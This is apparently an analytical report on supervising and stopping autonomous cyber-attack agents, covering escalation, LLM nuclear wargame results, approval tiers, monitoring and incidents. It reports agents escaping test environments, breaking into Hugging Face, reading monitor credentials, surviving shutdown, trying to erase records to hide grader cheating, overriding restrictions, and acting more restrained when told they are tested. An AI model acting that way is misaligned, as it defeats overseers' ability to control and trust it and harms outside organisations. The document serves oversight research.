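Caps on how often an agent can copy itself limit how many machines it reaches, but a single copy on an approved machine can still do far more than anyone approved. Suppose a state orders an agent only to copy files from the spare-parts network of a rival's air force. The rival has nuclear weapons, and the two countries are disputing some islands.

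The agent could escalate within the operation by disabling the parts database instead of reading it. It could escalate across targets by following a connection into a more sensitive network, such as the one that plans bomber flights. The operation could also cause escalation between states if the rival discovers the intrusion, mistakes it for the start of an attack and puts its forces on alert.

As in other operations, a commander should decide whether the agent may disable a database, and the official who approved the target should decide whether it may enter another network. That official needs advice from an analyst who knows what else depends on the network. Political leaders and their foreign ministry should decide on any action likely to worsen a crisis, because an operator may not know that the two governments are holding secret talks.

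To keep an agent from causing escalation between states, leaders have to set limits that software can check, such as a ban on entering any new military network while either side's forces are on alert. Telling the agent to avoid escalation is no use, because escalation depends on how the rival interprets what it finds.

### How an agent can escalate by mistake

A badly worded goal can lead an agent to escalate. Suppose an agent is ordered to keep access to a parts database for 60 days, and an administrator schedules an update that would close its way in. Disabling the update system would serve the goal, but it would also turn spying into sabotage. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that individual steps can look permissible but add up to serious harm. In this case, the agent would read the update schedule, obtain administrator rights and change one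 setting. A check on single commands might pass every step, so the likely result of the whole sequence must be checked too.

An agent may also mistake a routine event for a defensive reaction. If its stolen account stops working because the password expired, the agent might conclude that it has been discovered and rush to copy everything it can or delete the logs. The rival's staff would then see what looks like an attack in progress.

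The defenders may have automated systems too. Wilson and Donnelly's *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* describes software that isolates part of a network when it detects an intruder and reverses unauthorized changes. If such software cuts off one server, the agent might move to two others. The software might then isolate the whole air base, including the system that schedules bomber maintenance. The rival would have lost the use of an important system within minutes, although nobody on either side had chosen that outcome. Defensive software that counterattacks would make the escalation worse.

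Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars" that move too fast for people to oversee, and propose automatic circuit breakers. They give no example of such a war, so the warning is mostly conjecture. But a circuit breaker is easy to add. For instance, it could stop the agent whenever defenders block the agent twice within an hour.

### Intrusions into systems tied to nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and can order a launch. Armed forces increasingly use the same satellites and data centres for both this network and conventional war, an overlap scholars call entanglement. An agent sent to disrupt conventional forces could therefore blind a nuclear warning system without anyone intending it.

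The researchers who defined the HACCA doubt that such agents would lead states to choose war, but worry that they could cause one by accident. Agents make operations against military systems cheaper and so more frequent, and people understand how agents fail less well than how ordinary malware does. Governments would have time to talk after an attack on banks or hospitals. They might have much less after an intrusion into a system entangled with nuclear forces during a crisis, because it could look like preparation for a first strike, and a Russian missile takes only about 25 minutes to reach the United States. *When AI Runs the Operations*, the researchers' article in Just Security, adds that past operations stayed contained partly because the people running them could pause, redirect or abort them.

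Senior American officials consider the cyber threat to today's nuclear command system fairly small because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. But a firewall flaw in the 1990s could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines, and modernization is adding connections.

The danger also depends on the shape of the network. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that inadvertent nuclear use is most likely where conventional and nuclear forces share a few large hubs, because an attacker may mistake such a hub for a purely conventional target. Where the forces share many small nodes, she expects accidents instead. She considers attacks that undermine trust in data the most dangerous. An agent should therefore need at least as much authority to alter a military record as to delete it, even though altering it may seem milder.

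The counterargument is that cyber operations have rarely led to armed conflict. According to Schneider, studies of past operations, wars, wargames and surveys all suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent, and sometimes calm them. Their physical effects are usually limited, and they may provoke less emotion than open force. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines the proposition that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. No state treated even NotPetya as a reason for war. Nobody could call that software back, so the case also weakens the claim that human control explains the restraint.

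This record is reassuring about most intrusions, but it provides little evidence about nuclear command, where researchers have no large set of cases to study. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) therefore uses a wargame with 580 people in 115 teams. Each team played a cabinet in a crisis with another nuclear power. Some teams had a way into the other side's nuclear command, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither.

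Fear of their own weakness encouraged teams to delegate or automate launch authority, but gave them no immediate reason to strike first. The riskiest behaviour, including nuclear alerts and campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces, came from overconfidence in their ability to break into the rival's systems. An agent that merely reports a way into a rival's nuclear command could therefore make a crisis more dangerous by emboldening its own government.

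### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have been testing how language models handle crises since at least 2024. That year, Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

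Deadlines seem to have greatly affected escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. He also built in accidents, in which the program replaced a player's choice with a more severe one and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated an already extreme choice to that level.

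Models look more restrained when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. Their answers also varied between runs. All five runs of the same crisis question gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

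The length of a simulation may explain part of the difference. In 90 simulated conflicts, Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found that a score for the civilian casualties models would accept rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so the scenarios themselves probably account for some of the rise.

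Careful instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 wargame with one small model. Telling it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion goes too far for an agent that acts by itself, because some escalation remained under every setting they tried.

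### What a game says about a cyber agent

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. A model that looks restrained in an evaluation may therefore be less restrained in an operation, though none of these figures predicts how often a cyber agent would escalate.

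Presenting a request as a game can make models less likely to refuse it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 experiment with nine models, reports that several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in an academic game.

The menus are artificial too. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs left out requests for more information, which an agent should often make. The options in such games also have labels, such as "use of nuclear force", that make escalation obvious. In a real operation, an agent may restart a server with no sign that a warning radar depends on it, so games probably understate the risk of accidental escalation.

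They do show that the same model can make different choices in identical circumstances, and that wording and deadlines may change those choices. This matters more over a long operation. If an agent wrongly escalates in 1% of its decisions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong escalation in 200 decisions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If better instructions cut the error rate by 57%, the chance would still be about 58%. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also notes that no existing method can verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic escalation decision. The barrier to escalation therefore has to be outside the model.

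### Matching freedom to the stakes

Oktenli proposes such a barrier, much like the enforced limits in penetration testing. The agent's freedom depends on how critical the target is and whether anyone can reverse the effect. Before a high-stakes action, the agent waits a limited time for approval and aborts if none arrives. For each proposed action, the agent therefore acts, hands the decision to a person, holds or aborts. Oktenli reports no trial of the scheme. His main example is an armed drone, but the scheme suits network agents well.

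An agent that gets no answer to a request for approval should stop by default, because outsiders bear the risk if it proceeds. Proceeding would also give the agent more authority whenever a phone is dead or approvers are flooded with requests. If the agent stops, only the operation suffers, and its planners can guard against that by arranging a second phone. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) makes a similar case for letting agents in general withdraw from ambiguous or risky tasks, because errors build up over many steps. Stopping halfway through a change can itself do damage, so the agent must ask for approval before it begins one.

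The table applies these rules to the air-force operation.

| What happens | What is at stake | Outcome | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds more files in the parts database | Little, since copying changes nothing on the network | Act | It needs no answer |
| Its account stops working | The rival may have noticed it | Hold for a day, then ask the operator | It stays on hold until the order expires |
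| An update will close its way in, and it could disable the update system | The security of every machine on the network | Hand to the commander | It lets the update go ahead |
| It finds a connection to the flight-planning network | Bomber operations, and the rival's reading of the intrusion | Hand to the official who approved the target | It stays out |
| Defenders block it twice within an hour | A cycle of automated reactions | Hold at once and alert the operator | It disconnects after 30 minutes |
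| A server turns out to carry data from missile-warning radars | Nuclear command | Abort | It does not wait for an answer |

In the update case, under this rule, the agency loses a source it may have spent months acquiring if the commander is asleep, even though the agent could have kept it by changing one setting. But that setting protects the whole network, and changing it would open a gap that other intruders could use.

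The agent leaves the radar server without asking because each extra minute inside adds to the danger, and the human wargame suggests that officials with a way into nuclear command may make poor decisions about it. It should still report what it found so that nobody sends another agent there. The agent may not recognize radar data, so it should also ask before touching any server whose purpose it cannot establish.

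### When waiting costs the operation

The obvious objection is that a chance may disappear while the agent waits. How likely this is depends on how long access usually lasts. If it lasts *T* on average and could end at any moment, the chance of losing it during a wait of length *w* is:

1 − *e*^(−*w*/*T*)

If an agent's access lasts 30 days on average, a 20-minute wait for approval will lose that access about once in 2,000 times. If defenders are already searching and access lasts an hour on average, the same wait will lose it 28% of the time. The risk of losing access by waiting is therefore negligible for most spying but substantial once defenders have noticed something.

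Waiting for approval can also be a problem when an effect has to coincide with something else. Disabling an air-defence radar is useless after the aircraft have passed it. But planners know about the raid in advance, so a commander can approve that one step beforehand, for a named radar and a period of 20 minutes. Lohn also examines the proposition that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Most decisions to escalate belong to those slower levels.

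Oktenli responds that commanders will not trust an agent in a fight unless they can limit what it does, so they need control to make use of its speed. That may be true of armed forces in general, but some officers will still lose access, and some operations will fail, because nobody answered a request for approval in time.

Letting the agent decide whether to escalate when time is short would be a poor solution. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to use nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline, so an agent's judgement may be worst when delay does the most harm. A commander who cannot accept losing the operation at a particular step should get that step approved before launch, and the approval should state the conditions under which it lapses.

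## Supervising an agent after launch and stopping it

A commander can approve in advance only the steps that planners foresee. After launch, somebody has to notice when the agent does something unplanned and stop it if necessary. Both jobs get harder as agents get faster and their numbers grow.

### How much people can review

Suppose an agency runs 30 operations at once, each with one agent that takes one action a second. Together the agents take 108,000 actions an hour. A person who spends a minute on each action can check 60 an hour, so reviewing everything would take 1,800 people, or 5,400 to cover the whole day in three shifts. No agency will pay for that many reviewers, so agencies have to choose which actions people review.

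People should review an action individually when it is rare and hard to undo, such as deleting data or entering a system whose owner is new to the operation. An operator who takes five minutes over each decision can make 12 an hour. If that operator oversees 30 operations, each agent can request one decision every two and a half hours. If the agents need decisions more often, the agency needs more reviewers or fewer agents.

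Sampling suits routine actions that do little harm, such as listing files. It is good at catching mistakes an agent makes often but will probably miss one it makes only once. If one action in 1,000 breaks the rules, a reviewer who checks 60 at random has about a 6% chance of seeing a violation. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 checks, which is an hour's work for 50 people. If only one of the 108,000 actions is disastrous, the same reviewer has a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding it.

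A sample should also consist of whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody approved. OpenAI gives this reason for no longer relying on checks of single actions when its models run for hours or days. Software has to read the full record first and pick out what people should see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company's rule is to pause flagged activity if nobody clears it within 30 minutes, but an agent taking one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time.

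Some actions are too frequent for a person to review, or do their harm before a person could react. Only preset limits can deal with these actions, which include every outgoing connection and every attempt by the agent to copy itself. A program outside the model has to enforce the limits, as one does in civilian penetration tests.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and to overlook what it fails to flag. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 by giving students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, its users missed it about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same problems about 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although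 reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. These radiologists could check the image, whereas an officer supervising an agent often has only the agent's report.

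Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, whose mistakes a user can usually reverse. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Neither these data nor the two experiments covered anyone supervising an intrusion.

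Fuller explanations from the agent may not help. Dotterrer and colleagues, of the US Army Cyber Institute, cite research in high-risk settings showing that too much explanation overloads operators, and that explanations work best when the system also reports its confidence. A request for approval should therefore be short and state how confident the agent is.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

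OpenAI staff had a warning before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 but let the agents continue their cybersecurity test. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in August.

In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. The staff on duty traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

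Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first public statement and later updates that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff connected the two events on 20 July. That was 12 days after the agents reached the internet and 23 days after the alert the duty staff cleared.

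One likely reason for the decision in June is that the activity looked like what the test was meant to produce. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe machines, so an alert that it is doing so can look like a sign that the test is working. Anyone supervising an offensive agent constantly faces this problem, because a break-in looks much the same whether or not the target is approved. Alerts for such agents should therefore depend mainly on an action's target, and less on how suspicious the action looks.

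Stopping the agents took more than a single command. On 20 July responders ended the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that ran on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version running. The agents had also left material behind, and on 19 July agents based on a different model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access. An abort procedure therefore needs a list of every running copy and a search for whatever the agents left behind.

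OpenAI had another failure before it tightened the isolation of its tests, extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and centralized its incident response. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment in September. In November the company described a central halt system in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. At one action a second, an agent could take about 35 more actions after the decision, compared with 9,000 in the two and a half hours OpenAI took to stop the September agent.

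This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to act, and in June and July almost all of the delay came before that decision. OpenAI later ran its products' automatic review system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions, though staff would still have had to act on the flags. It would help to let whoever is on duty stop an agent without asking permission, and to require a more senior person's approval to restart it.

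### What Anthropic found in its logs

An agent can also do something so minor that nobody notices for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

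*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude therefore had to judge whether a false tip counted as destructive. A list of permitted actions, enforced by the program that carries them out, would have blocked the form even if no one had foreseen this case.

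The same Anthropic report, published on 9 October, describes Claude models exploiting flaws on outside servers, getting around restrictions on paid data, and submitting forms on a government website when they should have stopped before submitting. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The point at which a task is blocked is therefore a good time to alert a person, even if the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

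Anthropic had already disclosed the more serious cases in which Claude broke into real companies during tests. In one of them, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). In another, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one company's application, and it stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise. None of the organizations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them.

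A supervisor cannot count on that research model's restraint. Anthropic later edited the record of a run by another model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions.

To find these cases, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to get through them. The company now also checks for escapes while tests are running, using a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October the company said it was changing its training and had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until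 it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An intelligence agency could copy the classifier, but it could not turn off network access for an agent whose job is to enter somebody else's network.

### Staying hidden or staying supervised

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their models because they controlled the computers running them. A state that places an agent inside a foreign network has to reach it through that network, so frequent contact makes the agent easier to supervise but also easier to detect.

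Suppose each exchange of messages has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the agent, and the operation lasts 30 days.

| Contact | Exchanges in 30 days | Chance of exposure through contact | Actions between exchanges, at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 4,320 | 99% | 600 |
| Every hour | 720 | 51% | 3,600 |
| Every day | 30 | 3% | 86,400 |
| Every week | 4 | 0.4% | 604,800 |

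The choice is less stark than the last column suggests, because an agent that has to stay hidden usually has to work slowly too. The agents that most need to limit communication may therefore produce the fewest actions to review. If an agent takes one action every ten minutes and makes contact once a day, a person has 144 actions to review each day, which takes less than two and a half hours.

How much secrecy conflicts with supervision also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the operator's own server, every command already crosses the target's network boundary, so watching the agent adds no new messages. The operator can also stop the agent without reaching the target network, by halting the model's output, but any programs the agent has installed there will keep running. The conflict is worst when the model runs inside the target network, as it would have to in an isolated plant.

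Having the agent send a short report at fixed times is worth some extra risk of exposure, because operators would at least know from a missed report that something had changed. Having it call only when it needs a decision might reduce the risk of exposure, but operators could not tell whether a silent agent had nothing to ask or had stopped following its orders.

### What remains when contact is lost

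If operators cannot reach an agent, they have to rely on safeguards they built into it. The research that defined the HACCA describes two kinds. Onboard monitoring is a separate program that travels with the agent and regularly checks whether anyone has tampered with it or whether it has drifted from its objective. A fail-safe neutralizes the agent, for example by making it delete itself when the monitor finds something badly wrong. A fail-safe could also be a backdoor that only the operators can use, but that requires some form of contact with the agent.

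The same researchers say that many of these safeguards are immature and need more research and testing before anyone can rely on them. False alarms are part of the difficulty. Suppose a monitor checks the agent every hour, shuts it down if it detects a fault, and wrongly detects one in 0.5% of checks. Over 30 days, there is a 97% chance that the monitor will shut down an obedient agent. For the agent to have a 90% chance of running the full 30 days, the monitor could make no more than about one such error in 6,800 checks. Operators will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which will cause it to miss more real faults.

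The monitor also shares a machine with the agent it checks. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide cheating from automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors used. A monitor inside a foreign network would have no security team to support it, and a capable agent might have weeks to find a way around it.

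The fail-safes also create risks. Defenders who discover the operators' hidden way in could use it to take over the agent. An agent that deletes itself also destroys its log, so its operators may never learn what went wrong. For now, onboard safeguards are best treated as a backup. If operators won't be able to reach an agent, they should give it only powers whose misuse they could tolerate if every onboard safeguard failed.

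### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues use the term "control deficit" for the growing gap between what agents can do and the means people have to direct them responsibly. They argue that the deficit sustains itself. Operators do not trust agents that are unreliable and hard to understand, so organizations delay using them and never gain the experience needed to write good rules. Without those rules, advances reach adversaries as easily as anyone else, and the adversaries' attacks create pressure to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the original faults. Solving only one of these problems would therefore achieve little.

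Some of the paper's claims about capability are already out of date. It describes agents as unable to sustain multi-stage operations and reports that GPT-5.2 Codex never succeeded on a benchmark of them. It also predicts that fully autonomous operations against sophisticated adversaries will stay out of reach until agents perform consistently against realistic targets. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has completed AISI's hardened range in all 12 runs, and the agents in the July incident got from a test environment into another company's production servers without anyone directing them. The paper's doubts about whether agents can stay hidden through a long campaign have held up better, since Hugging Face caught those agents within days.

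Better agents make the deficit larger, so these outdated claims do not weaken the main argument. They do weaken the paper's near-term advice, which is to have people direct offensive operations because they can make up for the agents' weaknesses. As those weaknesses disappear, the case for keeping people involved has to rest on protecting outsiders instead. The idea that mistrust delays adoption also looks doubtful, since the attackers in Taiwan did not wait until their agents were trustworthy.

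### Whether human approval is too slow

People who think human approval is unworkable can point out that a person would need 60 hours to check one hour of an agent's work, and that a rival that skips approvals will finish long before then. The evidence on automation bias strengthens this case, because a hurried approval may add delay without judgement. Dotterrer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop, and say agents might avoid errors that people make under stress.

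This is a convincing argument against having people approve every action, but they can approve a plan and its limits instead. Before launch, a person decides what the agent is for, which systems it may touch and what it must never do. Software then checks each action against those limits, normally in a fraction of a second, and people decide only the exceptions. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened range took 5 hours 18 minutes. Six ten-minute decisions would have made the run about 19% longer, or less if the agent could do other permitted work while it waited.

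Dotterrer and colleagues regard how often people should check an agent's work as an unsolved problem. Checking everything loses the agent's speed, while checking too little lets errors build up unseen. Approving plans does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to choose which exceptions reach a person. But it lets them make that choice calmly before launch and revise it after each operation using the agent's logs.

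Plans tend to be weakest on what happens when the agent fails. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic saw most of its problems when Claude could not finish a task as given. An approved plan should therefore set how many attempts or hours the agent gets before it must stop and report failure. Software can count both, whatever the agent tries next.

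## Responding automatically beyond one's own networks

The argument that people are too slow is strongest in defence. Security software already blocks suspicious traffic without human approval. It is harder to decide whether the software should also act automatically on machines that belong to someone else. Active cyber defence means defensive measures that go beyond blocking and may reach into such machines. An agent that enters one without the owner's consent is carrying out an offensive operation, even if its purpose is to stop an attack.

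### Whose permission each response needs

Many attacks come through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, such as home routers, that an attacker controls from a server. An electricity company attacked through a botnet could respond, or ask its government to respond, in four main ways.

| Response | Where it takes effect | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the routers' traffic | The company's own network | Only the company's |
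| Redirect the traffic to a server that defenders control | An internet provider, or the firm that manages the attacker's web addresses | That firm's cooperation or a court order, which may have no force abroad |
| Delete the malware from the routers | Other people's devices | Each owner's consent or a warrant, and the other state's consent if the device is abroad |
| Disable the server that controls the botnet | Often a rented or hijacked machine abroad | The other state's consent, or a ground in international law for acting without it |

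Even redirecting traffic, which sounds mild, can hurt outsiders. In 2014 a US court let Microsoft take over web addresses run by the company No-IP because criminals were using some of them. No-IP said millions of its legitimate users lost service.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, explains that international law does not stop a state from using autonomous software for its own security. Legal problems begin when the software causes effects in another state. Governments disagree about how serious those effects must be. France considers that unauthorized entry into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain does not recognize a separate rule on sovereignty that such entry would break.

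### MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden told the magazine *Wired* about an NSA program called MonsterMind. He said the software would watch traffic entering the United States for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack automatically, and then counterattack the apparent source with no human involvement.

Snowden's account is the only substantial public evidence for the program. The NSA declined to comment, and the public record doesn't show who approved the program or whether it ever ran. If it operated under President Obama's 2012 directive, someone would have had to judge in advance that a whole class of counterattacks was unlikely to have significant consequences, without knowing the targets.

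Snowden objected that attackers can disguise their location. Someone in China might make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States would then hit a Russian hospital. A Japanese government briefing, the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), supports this objection. It explains that attackers stay hidden by working through hijacked machines, often several in a row. The machine from which an attack appears to come therefore usually belongs to another victim.

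### FBI removals under a warrant

American courts have gradually let the FBI do more on private devices. In 2011 a court allowed the government to replace the servers behind a botnet called Coreflood and tell infected computers to stop running the malware. The FBI asked for owners' written consent before deleting it. A 2016 change to the federal rules made such operations easier by allowing one judge to issue a warrant for hacked computers in many districts. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers without asking the owners first, and the FBI tried to notify them afterwards.

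The best-known removal targeted Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used old home and office routers to hide its preparations for attacks on American infrastructure. With a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers and blocked the group from reconnecting, after testing the commands on the same models. Owners could reverse the block by restarting their routers, though that left them open to reinfection. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, a Japanese blog post on active cyber defense, Jxck (2026) points out that these routers belonged to ordinary people, so the removal could itself look like unauthorized access.

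The warrants covered machines in the United States. In a later case, the French security firm Sekoia gained control of an address that computers infected with PlugX malware contacted for instructions. Sekoia could have sent them all a command to delete the malware, but it left that decision to each country's authorities. The FBI obtained warrants and, by January 2025, had removed PlugX from about 4,250 American computers.

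Software delivered the commands in these operations, but people had chosen which malware to remove and had written and tested the commands, and a judge had approved the plan. The judge approved a class of targets rather than a list of machines, which was fairly safe because the malware was distinctive and the command did little besides remove it. If an AI agent decided for itself how to clean each machine, the judge would no longer know what the warrant allowed.

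### Japan's active cyber defense law

Japan's parliament passed two laws on active cyber defense in May 2025, and the program began operating on 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). The police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may now enter a server that shows signs of preparing an attack and neutralize it, for instance by deleting harmful programs. A senior official quoted in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) compared this to being able to strike enemy bases.

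For police operations, a specially designated officer must find that serious harm to life, health or property is likely if nobody acts, and that the need is urgent. The officer then needs prior approval from an independent five-member commission appointed by the prime minister with the consent of both houses of parliament. If the server may be abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law permits the measure. Similar rules apply to the Self-Defense Forces, which generally need an order from the prime minister before they act to protect civilian systems.

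Each campaign also has an overall policy above these individual approvals. In its guidelines, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), Japan's National Security Council requires ministers to deliberate on a response policy before anyone acts against machines abroad. A typical policy would cover repeated attacks by one group on one sector. The guidelines also refer to the legal duty to notify the machine's administrator, which gives the owner a chance to object, even if only after the action.

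The commission neither plans the operations nor gains from their success, so it comes close to being the outside approver that most state operations lack. However, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* calls its effectiveness and independence unclear.

The bigger weakness is an exception for emergencies. When there is no time to get the commission's approval, officers may act first and notify the commission promptly afterwards, and the commission can then only make recommendations. An attack run by AI agents may take minutes, so officers could claim this exception almost every time. However, the commission must report the number of approvals and after-the-fact notifications to parliament, which would show whether officers were using the exception routinely. The briefing lists no similar exception for consulting the foreign minister,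 so an officer acting abroad has to wait for that consultation even in an emergency.

The only automatic step the briefing describes is the sorting of communications data. Software keeps technical details linked to an attack, such as network addresses, and deletes the rest. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that the power to collect this data takes effect only in November 2027, almost 14 months after the power to neutralize servers. Until then the government has to find attacking servers by other means, such as reports from infrastructure companies and information from foreign governments.

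The pressure to use the new power is already high. In late October, Japan's government said it wanted to disable computers behind a growing number of attacks (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*). SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports that the government announced an emergency package in early November, after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies. Jxck notes that the government does not publicize the measures, so outsiders may not hear about the first neutralization when it happens. It will probably take place abroad, since 99.4% of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses.

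### Project Griffin

The US Army wants far more automation than Japan, but only inside its own networks. Project Griffin grew out of an exercise in spring 2026, where executives from 14 technology companies discussed how to respond to an imagined war in 2027 in which an adversary's AI attacks kept adapting to the Army's defences. Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told reporters that if AI merely helped human defenders, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army's cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with a different tolerance for risk in wartime.

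The Army's request to companies, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, limits the system to the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. When suspicious behaviour passes a set threshold, the system may isolate a computer or block traffic through existing security tools. It must open or update a service ticket for every action, which creates an audit trail.

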